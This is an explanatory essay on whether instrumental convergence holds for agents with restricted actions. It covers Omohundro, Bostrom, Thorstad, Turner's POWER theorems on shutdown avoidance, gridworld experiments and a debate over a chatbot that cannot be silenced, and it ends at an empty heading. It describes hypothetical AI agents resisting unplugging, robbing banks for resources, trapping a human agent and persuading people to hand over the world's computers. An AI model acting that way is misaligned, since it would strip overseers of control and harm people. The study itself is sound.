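# Whether instrumental convergence holds for agents with restricted actions and fixed capabilities

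## What does instrumental convergence claim, and which agents are in question?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different ultimate goals will tend to seek the same means. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both get further with more electricity, money and time, and neither would get anywhere after someone had switched it off. By that reasoning, almost any capable agent would seek survival, resources and power. The thesis is prominent in discussions of AI safety because it offers a way to predict dangerous behaviour in a system whose goals nobody knows in detail.

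The usual arguments for instrumental convergence assume an agent that can act freely in the world, including by building things, taking things and modifying itself. Some agents are far more restricted. A program may only be able to write text, and a theorist can further suppose that nothing ever changes its capabilities. Whether instrumental convergence holds for such an agent depends on precisely what the thesis claims and how the agent is restricted.

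### Two statements of the thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a number of "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". According to his abstract, a goal-seeking system will model its own operation and improve itself. It will clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and it will try to act as economists' rational agents do. It will protect that function from modification and guard whatever measures its utility against corruption. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

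In both *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro used the example of a robot whose utility function rewards only winning games of chess. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would help its search, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. All of these reasons come from its goal of winning chess games, and none requires a wish to live or ill will towards people.

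Later writers usually quote the wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). He separated final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental values, which matter because of what they lead to. He proposed that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". They are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discussed five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and so doesn't fit cases like filing a tax return, which most people have good instrumental reasons to do.

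Bostrom's version of the thesis allows for exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent that arrives after its competitors have claimed everything within reach may gain nothing by expanding. An agent without efficient technology for turning raw matter into something useful may use more resources gathering matter than it gains. A single situation in which some item on the list is useless therefore doesn't refute the thesis. A whole class of agents for which most of the list is useless would count against it, and agents with narrow actions and fixed capabilities are a plausible candidate.

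According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), survival, resources, information and cognitive enhancement all give an agent more power to achieve its goals, although power as such plays little explicit role in Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's. If that is right, the question for a confined agent is whether its power can go up or down at all.

### Useful means and pursued means

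In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's sentence, which he calls goal realization and goal pursuit. Goal realization is the claim that certain things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom asserts goal realization and infers goal pursuit from it.

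Thorstad doubts that the consequence follows. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people. An agent with several goals may therefore decline to use a very useful means. Thorstad distinguishes goal realization from catastrophic goal pursuit, the much stronger claim that agents would seek such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks arguments for existential risk from power-seeking need this stronger claim.

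In Thorstad's bank example, the money in the vault would help him, but he leaves it there. Restrictions on an agent's actions bear on an earlier step of the thesis, because the money might not help a suitably confined agent at all. If it doesn't, goal realization fails, and the inference from usefulness to pursuit never arises.

### A model of acting over time

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) moved the discussion to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards. It used the field's standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another.

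Take a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with three places in a row: a kitchen, a hall, and the foot of a staircase that goes down from the hall. These are the states. The actions are left, right and stay. In the kitchen, right leads to the hall, and left runs into the wall and changes nothing. In the hall, left leads back to the kitchen and right sends the robot down the stairs. At the foot of the stairs the wheels still turn, but every action leaves the robot where it is. (If a rug in the hall stopped the wheels one time in ten, the model would list both outcomes with their probabilities.)

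A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "in the hall go left, everywhere else stay". The discount rate, written γ, is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this step's. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible total reward over time, discounted this way.

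Suppose the kitchen is worth 1 per step, the hall 0 and the foot of the stairs 3. The model allows any goal, even one this unusual for a vacuum cleaner. A robot that starts in the kitchen and stays there earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A robot that goes straight to the foot of the stairs earns 1 in the kitchen, nothing in the hall and 3 at every step from then on, for a total of 1 + 3γ²/(1 − γ). Going to the stairs is better whenever γ exceeds one third. At γ = 0.9 it earns 25.3, against 10 for staying in the kitchen; at γ = 0.2 it earns 1.15, against 1.25. At γ = 1 the robot maximises its average reward over the long run, so the one step without reward in the hall does not affect the choice.

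Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and leave it to later work to extend the theory to the imperfect policies that real training produces. Within their model, this choice removes Thorstad's distinction between the means that are useful to an agent and the means it pursues. The agent has one reward function, which has to contain everything it cares about, including its scruples. A robber's respect for the law would appear as a low reward in every state in which he has robbed a bank. An optimal policy then takes whatever means is best on balance, so the agent pursues what is most useful to it. Outside the model, the distinction still matters, because we have to ask whether a real system behaves like an optimiser at all, which Thorstad notes is not obvious, and which reward functions it is likely to have.

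### An agent outside its world

The agents in question have fixed capabilities in the sense that nothing that happens, including their own actions, can change their reasoning, their goals or their list of actions. In an MDP, a policy maps states to actions and is not itself part of any state. Events can move the robot vacuum cleaner to the foot of the stairs, but they cannot make its policy worse, replace its reward function or remove "left" from its list of actions. Researchers sometimes call such agents Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

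Omohundro's systems are very different, because changing their own software or hardware is among the most important things they can do. In his talk he called it hopeless to try to prevent this. He argued that a system kept away from its machine code will treat the barrier as a problem to solve, and that one given a revulsion against altering itself may build a second agent to do the computations it cannot do. But he was describing a barrier that engineers put around a machine in the world, whereas the MDP stipulates that there is nothing behind the barrier to reach. This is an idealisation, because every real program runs on hardware that someone can unplug. It also doesn't rule out building a second machine, which is just another object in the environment, and an MDP can contain states in which that machine exists.

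An agent can also be restricted in what its goal is about. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects to Omohundro that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so the program cannot pursue them through tactics in the outside world. This seems right for a program whose states are board positions, but it does not apply to a robot whose utility function counts games won in the real world. The piece itself goes on to raise the case of algorithms with a wider search space. Agents with narrow actions and broad states are harder to judge. An example is a program that can only emit text but whose model of the situation includes the people who read it and everything they then do.

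### Few actions, fixed actions, fixed influence

"Restricted actions" can mean several things, and arguments about convergence go wrong when one of them slides into another.

In the simplest sense, an agent has restricted actions if it has few to choose from. A telegraph operator's key is either up or down, but the operator can use it to order a shipment, hire a lawyer or start a run on a bank. A short list of actions limits what an agent can do in a single step, but it limits much less over a thousand steps, because the effect of a message depends on how its readers respond.

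A fixed action set, by contrast, gives the agent the same actions to choose from in every state, whether or not they still have any effect. The agent can therefore still lose power. For example, a telegraph operator can still press the key after someone has cut the line, but the message won't get through. Turner and colleagues use one action set for all states throughout their theory. They define a terminal state as one in which every action leads back to that same state, and they note that models often represent shutdown this way.

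Fixed influence is the much stronger condition that nothing in the environment can reduce or increase the effects of the agent's actions. The operator does not meet it, because a cut wire makes every later click useless and a line of credit from a bank makes the same clicks move far more money. A diarist would meet it if their goals concerned only the contents of the diary, and they wrote one word a day in indelible ink, in a book that never fills up and that nobody can close or destroy. No word written today would give tomorrow's word more or less effect. The number of available actions does not matter. The diarist would have fixed influence with two words to choose from or a million, while the operator, with two key positions, does not. A 2021 dispute over a chatbot that nothing can silence was about what happens to instrumental convergence under this condition.

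### What becomes of the classic goals

Some of Bostrom's five goals drop out when the agent is modeled as outside its environment, even if its actions are unrestricted. Goal preservation drops out entirely, because no state exists in which the agent has a different reward function, so no action could protect the one it has. This is a large omission by Bostrom's standards, since he considered keeping one's goals in a sense more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself and change bodies.

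The MDP model also excludes self-improvement, because better reasoning cannot improve an optimal policy and nothing can alter that policy. It excludes the search for information about the present state too, which Bostrom treated together with cognitive enhancement. He imagined a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips that keeps acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32. In an MDP, the machine would have nothing to check, because its policy takes the true state as input. Turner and colleagues concede that most real tasks are only partially observable, so this exclusion may not hold outside the model. A real program with very few outputs could still have reason to use them to access its own code, protect its goals or gather information.

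Bostrom's argument for self-preservation is that an agent that still exists later can then act to achieve its goal. Having few actions does not weaken this argument. If anything, the telegraph operator, with only one wire, has more reason than most to keep people from cutting it. A fixed action set does not weaken the argument either. In the staircase example, a robot whose reward lies in the kitchen has reason to keep off the stairs, which is effectively self-preservation. Only fixed influence rules out this reason for self-preservation. The computer on which people suppose the agent is running may burn down in the environment, but the agent's outputs will keep having the same effects, so the agent loses no ability to act.

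Better technology that consists of faster algorithms for the agent's own thinking is excluded along with self-improvement. Better external tools are still worth having for an agent with few actions or a fixed action set. So is the second machine from Omohundro's talk, provided that the agent's actions can get someone to build it. Under fixed influence, no tool can increase what the agent's later actions achieve, so the agent loses that reason for wanting tools.

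An agent with fixed influence cannot gather money or computers now in order to do more with its actions later. It may still bring about states in which someone or something holds a great deal of both. Its reward function might assign those states high values, or a single message might start a process that collects resources and spends them on the agent's goal without further instruction. Fixed influence allows both cases, because neither requires the agent's later actions to become stronger. Turner's theorems provide one way to determine, by counting goals, whether a wide range of them or only a few unusual ones would favour such a process.

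## What has been proved about when optimal policies seek power?

Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. They also proved that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown if the agent maximises average reward. "Power" and "most" have technical meanings in these results. The proofs don't require a minimum number of actions. Their conditions depend on which states lead to which others, so they can hold when an agent has only two actions, and even a million actions don't guarantee that they hold.

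### Describing what an agent can bring about

The theory starts without a reward function and asks which futures are available to the agent. It describes a future by a visit distribution, which is a list with one entry per state. Each entry records how much time the agent spends in that state under a given policy, with every step counting γ times as much as the step before. For a policy π that starts in state s, the visit distribution is

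f(π, s) = E[e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is s, sₜ is the state after t steps, e(x) is a list with 1 for state x and 0 for every other state, and E averages over any chance events.

The robot vacuum cleaner again starts in the kitchen, with γ = 0.9. If it stays there, its visit distribution over kitchen, hall and stairs is (10, 0, 0). If it goes straight to the foot of the stairs, the distribution is (1, 0.9, 8.1). A policy's total reward is the sum of each entry times that state's reward, so with rewards of 1, 0 and 3 the totals are 10 and 25.3, as before. The visit distributions describe the agent's options without the reward function, which is needed only to determine which option is best.

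Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of all visit distributions available from s. At the foot of the stairs, this set has one member because every policy keeps the robot there. In the kitchen it has several, but some are dominated. For example, a robot that shuttles between kitchen and hall forever can never do strictly better than one that settles in whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues exclude dominated distributions and write F_nd(s) for the set that remains.

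### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward an agent can get from state s, so it measures how well the agent can achieve one particular goal from there. Averaging it over a distribution D of reward functions measures how well the agent can achieve goals in general. They make two corrections to this average. They subtract the reward of the current state, since the agent is already there and had no say in it, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

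POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D

POWER is therefore a kind of average reward per step, starting with the next step, for an agent that is given a random goal and pursues it perfectly.

The paper's main example is a small map with a starting point and three exits. One exit leads straight to a terminal state, which we can call the pit. The left exit leads through a passage to two rooms, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it can only return to L1. The right exit leads through another passage to rooms R1 and R2, where the agent can stay in either room or move between them.

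Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In the pit, the agent gets the same reward at every step. Its expected total is ½ × 1/(1 − γ), and after the two corrections the pit's POWER is ½, the average of one draw. From R1, the agent compares the rewards of R1 and R2 and settles in the better room. The average of the higher of two uniform draws is ⅔, so its expected total is ½ + ⅔ × γ/(1 − γ). The formula subtracts the ½, which is the expected reward for starting in R1, and rescales the rest to give R1 a POWER of ⅔.

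The POWER of L1 lies in between, because the agent can move to L2 but cannot stay there. If L2 has the higher reward, the agent can visit it only every other step, so the POWER of L1 is (⅔ + ½γ)/(1 + γ). This falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1.

These numbers depend on the reward distribution. If the only possible goal is to be in the pit, the pit has as much POWER as any state can have. So ranking states by POWER under uniform rewards doesn't by itself show that one state is more powerful than another in general. Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare states that didn't depend on choosing one distribution.

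### Counting reward functions

The same difficulty affects the question of what an agent will do. An action's optimality probability is the probability that some optimal policy for R takes that action when R is drawn from D. If γ = 0, only the next state's reward matters, so going left and going right are equally likely to be optimal when all rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If γ = 1, the rewards in the rooms matter instead of those in the passages. With uniformly distributed rewards, the optimality probabilities are then about 47% for the right exit, 29% for the left and 24% for the pit. But a distribution concentrated on goals that reward L1 would make left certain to be optimal.

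Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations to get a statement that holds for every distribution. A permutation keeps the same list of rewards but changes which states receive them. They call the set of these permutations the orbit of the reward function.

There are six ways to assign the robot vacuum cleaner's rewards of 1, 0 and 3 to its three states. From the hall, the robot can reach any state within one step and stay there, so it should go to the one with reward 3. In four of the six versions that state is the kitchen or the hall, so the robot should keep off the stairs. But the original goal is one of the other two, in which the reward of 3 is at the foot of the stairs and the robot should go down them.

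In the paper's sense, f₁ is at least f₂ for most reward functions, written f₁ ≥most f₂, if every reward function's orbit has at least as many permuted versions for which f₁ > f₂ as versions for which f₁ < f₂. Versions for which the two sides are equal don't count. A reward function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit and doesn't count towards either side. The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, whose orbits consist of the same distribution with the states relabelled.

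The definition compares two things at a time. On the map, going right beats going left for most reward functions, but with uniform rewards and γ = 1, no single exit is optimal more than half the time. It also gives each permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues note that designers may be more likely to specify some permutations than others, which matters a good deal when using a result about most goals to predict what a particular agent will do.

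### Why the larger branch wins

Swapping the two passages, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2 turns each visit distribution available by going left into one available by going right. The right side also offers an extra option, because the agent can settle in R2 but not in L2. Turner and colleagues describe this by saying that the right branch contains a copy of the left. The relabelling, which they call φ, must be a set of swaps, so that applying it twice returns every state to its original name.

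Now take any reward function R for which going left is strictly better, and apply the swap to its rewards. The best the agent can do on the right is now at least as good as the best it could do on the left before, because the old left-hand rewards have moved to a copy of the left branch. The best it can do on the left is now no better than the best it could do on the right before, for the same reason in reverse. Writing left(R) and right(R) for the best values available through each exit:

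left(φR) ≤ right(R) < left(R) ≤ right(φR)

So for the swapped reward function, going right is strictly better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Therefore, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

Some reward functions favour going right both before and after the swap. Suppose γ = 1, R2 has a reward of 1, L1 has 0.6, and everything else has 0. The agent should go right and stay in R2. After the swap, L2 has 1 and R1 has 0.6. Going right is still better, because the agent can stay in R1 for an average reward of 0.6, while on the left it can alternate between the rooms for an average of 0.5.

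Proposition 6.6 applies this reasoning to POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1, over all distributions with bounded rewards. If s also has some non-dominated option beyond the copy, the reverse inequality fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. R1 therefore has more POWER than L1 for most distributions, not just for the uniform distribution used above.

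Proposition 6.9 applies it to actions. Suppose an agent in state s can take action a or action a′, and the visit distributions that begin with a contain a copy of those that begin with a′. The proposition has two conclusions, each with a condition of its own:

- If a′ cannot lead back to s, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions. Without this condition, the agent could take a′, return to s and then take a, so it would have given nothing up.
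- If the agent can get from s into the states behind a and a′ only by taking one of these actions, or one with identical effects, then a has at least as high an optimality probability as a′ for most distributions. This condition ensures that swapping the rewards behind the two actions leaves the agent's other choices as they were.

Both conclusions hold for every γ. If a also offers a non-dominated option outside the copy, neither reverse inequality holds for γ strictly between 0 and 1. The map meets all the conditions, so most reward functions favour going right and most distributions give right more POWER.

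For one branch to contain a copy of the other, it must have options that match the other's in structure and timing. Having more options isn't enough. If each branch contains a copy of the other, the argument applies in both directions, so the votes are equal in every orbit and counting goals gives no reason to expect one choice over the other.

### Long-run behaviour and shutdown

Exact copies are easier to find at γ = 1, because the average reward then depends on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, and not on the route it took to get there. Turner and colleagues call a list of these shares a recurrent state distribution, or RSD. A vacuum cleaner that settles in the kitchen has an RSD of (1, 0, 0), and one that keeps shuttling between kitchen and hall has (½, ½, 0). RSD(s) is the set of RSDs available from state s, and RSD_nd(s) contains those that are strictly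 best for some reward function.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes, D and D′, both within RSD(s). Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the outcomes in RSD_nd(s) outside both sets have no states in common with those inside them. Then

P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average)

where P(D, average) is the probability that an outcome in D gives the highest average reward. The reverse inequality fails if D has an extra outcome, outside the copy, that is strictly best for some reward function. In short, optimal policies at γ = 1 tend to end up in the larger set of outcomes, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.

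The result about shutdown is a special case. Turner and colleagues call a state a 1-cycle if the agent can stay in it. According to Corollary 6.14, if an agent in s can reach and stay in two different states x and x′, then

P(RSD(s) without e(x), average) ≥most P({e(x)}, average)

If there is a third such state, the reverse inequality fails. No single resting place is likely to be best for most goals. If an agent's only long-run outcomes are n resting places, and their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each place has a 1 in n chance of being the best.

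The corollary is about where an agent ends up, so the agent may still pass through x on the way. For example, a robot might cross the centre of a room many times, even though most goals don't make it optimal to idle there forever. But an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so if it tends not to end up in one, it must tend not to enter it. Models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and the paper therefore concludes that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

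Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which a player steers through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. They keep the rules of movement but discard the score, so a reward function can assign any number to any configuration of the game. When a ghost is immediately to the player's left, going left leads to a "game over" state that shows the final configuration forever, while going in other directions leaves thousands of other RSDs reachable. By the corollary, for most reward functions it is optimal at γ = 1 not to go left, and most of these reward functions have nothing to do with eating dots or scoring points.

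Pac-Man can move in only a few directions, and he doesn't become more intelligent during the game. The corollary applies because death removes almost everything his later moves could have brought about. Most goals therefore favour escaping a ghost, but some of them do so only because they favour a different death. Each configuration in which Pac-Man can die has its own "game over" state, so a goal that assigns the highest reward to dying in the far corner also favours escaping a ghost that would kill him elsewhere. The corollary therefore doesn't imply that most goals favour living forever.

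The theorem and the corollary concern γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left it to future work to connect optimality probabilities at γ = 1 with those at discount rates just below 1.

### When the best move gives up POWER

These results do not prove that optimal agents move towards states with high POWER. Ofer, a user of the forum LessWrong, gave a counterexample during a 2021 exchange with Turner. An agent starts in a state where it can stay or move permanently to any of four other states. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the starting state has a POWER of 5/6, the average of the highest of five draws, and each of the other four has a POWER of ½. An agent that maximized its POWER would therefore never move, but leaving is optimal whenever one of the other four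 states has the highest reward.

But staying is optimal only if the starting state has the highest of the five rewards, a 1 in 5 chance. Otherwise, the agent should leave at once and lose most of its POWER. Ofer aimed the example at a claim in an earlier draft of the paper that actions allowing strictly more control over the future are always both power-seeking and useful for most goals.

Turner conceded that the sentence was poorly worded. He also pointed out that Theorem 6.13 gives the right answer here, because the four other resting places contain a copy of the starting state, so most reward functions favour leaving. Corollary 6.14 gives the same answer. Pac-Man avoids the ghost, and Ofer's agent leaves its most powerful state, because each has more places to end up elsewhere.

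Appendix B of the revised paper has a similar example, in which seeking POWER is a detour. An agent can go north, to a state from which it can reach three long-run outcomes, or north-east, to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the northern state has a POWER of ¾ and the north-eastern state has a POWER of ⅔. Yet the optimality probability is ⅓ for going north and ⅔ for going north-east. The agent has a reason to go north only if the best outcome is the one it can't reach from the north-eastern state, because an agent that already knows its goal gains nothing from keeping open an outcome it will never use.

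POWER measures how much an agent could get from a state on average, whereas optimality probability measures how often an action is optimal. The two agree at what Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues consider such forks reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. The Pac-Man example is close to such a fork, but Ofer's example isn't, because the agent that stays put can still change course later.

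Optimality probability is the more relevant quantity for the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is about what agents with many different goals would do, and Ofer's agent would usually give up its POWER.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems cover only finite MDPs in which the agent knows the current state. Irregular randomness in an environment can prevent one set of outcomes from being an exact copy of another, and the theorems don't cover sets that are almost copies. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise but don't prove it.

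These results also cover only optimal policies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends them to a wide range of other ways of making decisions and puts lower bounds on the strength of the tendency. The bounds address a weakness in the original definition, which guarantees only that the winner in every orbit gets at least half of the votes that count.

The largest gap is resource acquisition, which Bostrom and Omohundro both expected of capable agents. Turner and colleagues only conjecture, extrapolating from their results, that at discount rates close to 1, most goals would make it optimal to gain power by gathering resources at other agents' expense. They say they have no formal understanding of whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Their proved results are closer to Bostrom's self-preservation than to his resource acquisition,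 and depend on shutdown being a state that cuts the agent off from other outcomes.

### Computing POWER in mazes

Edouard Harris computed POWER in a series of gridworlds, simple environments made of square cells. The agent can stay where it is or move up, down, left or right, unless a wall is in the way. Harris drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, computed an optimal policy for each set of rewards, and averaged the results. Gladstone AI, the company he co-founded, later released the code as POWERplay.

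On a three-by-three grid, POWER was highest in the centre and lowest in the corners. In a seven-by-seven maze with γ = 0.01, it was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. All junctions had roughly the same POWER, whether near the edge or the middle, because an agent this short-sighted considers almost nothing beyond its next step. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was highest at a few central cells. An agent at an outlying junction needs at least 10 steps to reach the far corner, while an agent at a central junction can reach any cell within 7 steps. Harris found the same pattern on an irregular grid with 220 cells.

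The robot vacuum cleaner's flat shows this effect on a small scale. The hall has a POWER of ¾ at every γ above 0, because the robot can reach all three places from there within a step. The kitchen has a POWER close to ⅔ when the robot is very short-sighted, because the robot is then in effect choosing only between the kitchen and the hall. The kitchen's POWER rises towards ¾ as the robot becomes more far-sighted.

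The differences in POWER between cells in these mazes are small for patient agents. Turner and colleagues proved that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by no more than 0.01. The seven-by-seven maze has 31 cells, and as γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 31/32 in every cell, including dead ends. A bad position in a maze delays an agent, which matters little if the agent is patient. Being caught by the ghost in Pac-Man rules out every other outcome, however patient the agent is.

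Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents in the same maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learned an optimal policy for each of its sampled reward functions while the AI agent moved at random. They then froze the human agent's policies and let the AI agent learn the best response to each. The two agents' rewards were statistically independent, so neither agent's goal opposed the other's. Each reward depended on both agents' positions, which gave 31 × 31 = 961 joint states.

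With γ = 0.1, the human agent's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI agent was in a corridor and 0.653 when it was at a junction. Across all joint states, the two agents' POWER had a correlation of −0.54, so states that made one agent more able to achieve its goals tended to make the other less able. The agents could pass through each other in this version, so neither could block the other. They affected each other only because one agent's move changed which rewards the other could get.

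In a second version, the agents could not occupy the same cell. The correlations between their POWER were:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other and so did better apart. It worsened the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI agent now had the most POWER in states where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. This effect appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. In reply to a reader, Harris noted that the AI agent had more POWER when it could block the corridor than when it was blocking it, since standing at the entrance would also limit its own options.

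Harris calls the results of the series "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". That seems too strong. The computations show where POWER is high and how one agent's POWER relates to another's, but Ofer's example shows that optimal agents may leave high-POWER states at once. The same reply to a reader suggests that Harris would expect this. He hypothesises that an agent such as a paperclip maximiser would first build up POWER and then use it to pursue its goal, and he proposes testing this by tracking POWER along an agent's path.

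The design of the two-agent experiments also favours the AI agent, which learns last, against an opponent that can no longer adapt. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. The AI agent's initial policy was random in all the published runs, but they report that it affected the results fairly strongly in early tests. They also point out that real rewards are often sparser than uniform ones. The experiments still show that two agents with unrelated goals and a handful of moves each can have opposed instrumental interests, at least in a maze where one agent's position changes the value of the other's moves.

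## What happens when an agent can only emit text and nothing can silence it?

If an agent's text always appears, and every sequence of texts leads to a different state, then most goals favour no opening message over any other. Turner argued this in a long exchange with Ofer, whose example was a chatbot that keeps writing after its customer has left. They agreed on the mathematics early on but disagreed about whether it showed that instrumental convergence fails for such an agent or that Turner's way of counting goals fails to detect it.

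The exchange took place in the comments under *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (2021). In that post, Turner argued that once engineers have decided how an agent encodes states and actions, the task's dynamics determine the rest of the MDP. He was replying to people, including Ofer, who thought his results depended on subjective modelling choices.

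### A sales chatbot that keeps writing

Ofer accepted that when an agent can lose its ability to influence its environment, POWER will generally be higher in states where it has kept that ability, but he doubted that every real problem allows such a loss. His example was a chatbot that does a salesperson's job and learns by reinforcement learning. Each run is one conversation with a customer, and the state is all the text the two have written so far.

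The customer eventually closes the browser window. If the state leaves out whatever the chatbot writes after that, the chatbot has lost its influence, like Pac-Man after the ghost has caught him. If the state includes those messages, the chatbot can always write another, and each one changes the state. In that case, Ofer said, POWER is the same in every state if the states' rewards are independent draws from one distribution.

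Turner agreed and didn't see a problem. As far as he could tell, nothing in this setting was useful for most goals, so a measure of power should not vary. Ofer thought a capable enough chatbot would still have reason to seek power.

Ofer then said that he had been imagining an enormous MDP that resembles our world, with a real human as the customer. To avoid the question of what happens in the model when the computer running the agent is down, he supposed that the environment contains no such computer. At each step the agent chooses a string of text, which appears somewhere in the world as if by magic. People can act on the string or ignore it, but they can't stop the next one from appearing. He added that the agent's sequence of past strings might uniquely determine the state, in which case POWER would again be equal everywhere.

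### The regular tree

This environment can be drawn as a regular tree, with an arrow from each state for every string the agent could emit. Nothing can silence the agent, so every state has the same number of arrows. No two sequences of strings lead to the same state, so the branches never rejoin. Chance plays no part, because if the strings determine the state, people always respond to the same strings in the same way.

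A much duller task has the same tree. The agent fills a row of empty slots in order, putting one string in each, and the state is the row of strings so far. Turner called Ofer's world a "reskin" of this task. The two MDPs are isomorphic, which means their states and actions can be paired so that paired actions always lead to paired states. Each state of Ofer's world is paired with the row of strings that produces it.

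Relabelling states can't change how many reward functions make an action optimal. So if most reward functions made it optimal to take over the world in Ofer's model, most would also make it optimal to put the corresponding strings into the slots. Turner thought that conclusion was absurd, and called this reasoning "a knock-down argument".

Ofer's world seems very different from a row of slots because it contains people, banks and computers. Ofer argued that the usual reasons for instrumental convergence apply in exactly this kind of complicated environment with many actors. Turner replied that convergence depends on the structure of the environment, and that complexity and the presence of actors don't establish it. He said Ofer was missing that "the environment can't affect the agent's capabilities or available actions". Even if a war broke out or a company bought every computer on earth,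 the agent would still have the same strings to choose from at the next step, each with a different effect, so its influence is fixed.

Both of Ofer's assumptions are necessary for this result, since a tree whose branches never rejoin can still have more final states on one branch than on another. *MDPs are not subjective*, the version of the post on Turner's website, includes a diagram of such a tree. From the starting state, the agent can go down to a single state that it can never leave, or right, towards three such states. If the four states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution and γ = 1, going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

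### The three-symbol chatbot

We can check the argument by hand with a much smaller agent. Suppose a chatbot always emits exactly three symbols, each a or b, and nothing can stop it. The state is the transcript so far. The transcript starts empty and ends as one of eight complete ones: aaa, aab, aba, abb, baa, bab, bba or bbb. After that, it never changes. The three-symbol limit keeps the model finite, as Turner's theorems require.

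Suppose each of the eight complete transcripts has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 1, so that only the complete transcript's reward matters. Each transcript is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Four begin with a and four with b, so each first symbol is optimal with probability ½.

The two first symbols also lead to the same POWER. The highest of n uniform draws from 0 to 1 averages n/(n + 1). (The chance that at least one draw exceeds x is 1 − xⁿ, and integrating that from 0 to 1 gives n/(n + 1).) Each first symbol leaves four complete transcripts within reach, so POWER is 4/5 after either one.

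No transcript is optimal for more goals than any other, but a chatbot with a particular goal can still prefer one. If bab has a reward of 0.9 and every other transcript has a reward of 0.2, the chatbot should write bab. An observer who knows only that the chatbot is optimal and that its rewards are random should assign each transcript a probability of 1/8, as with three fair coin flips.

Turner's conclusion that most goals don't lead to a takeover of the world's computers depends on both the regular tree and the premise that only a small share of possible texts would cause a takeover. Suppose that one of the eight transcripts, bab, would persuade its readers to hand over control of the world's computers. An optimal chatbot with random rewards writes bab one time in eight, as often as it would appear if coin flips chose the symbols. If five of the eight transcripts had that effect, the chatbot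 would cause a takeover five times in eight, even though a and b might still be tied as first symbols. The premise is easy to grant for long texts, since most of them are gibberish.

### A proposition that applies in both directions

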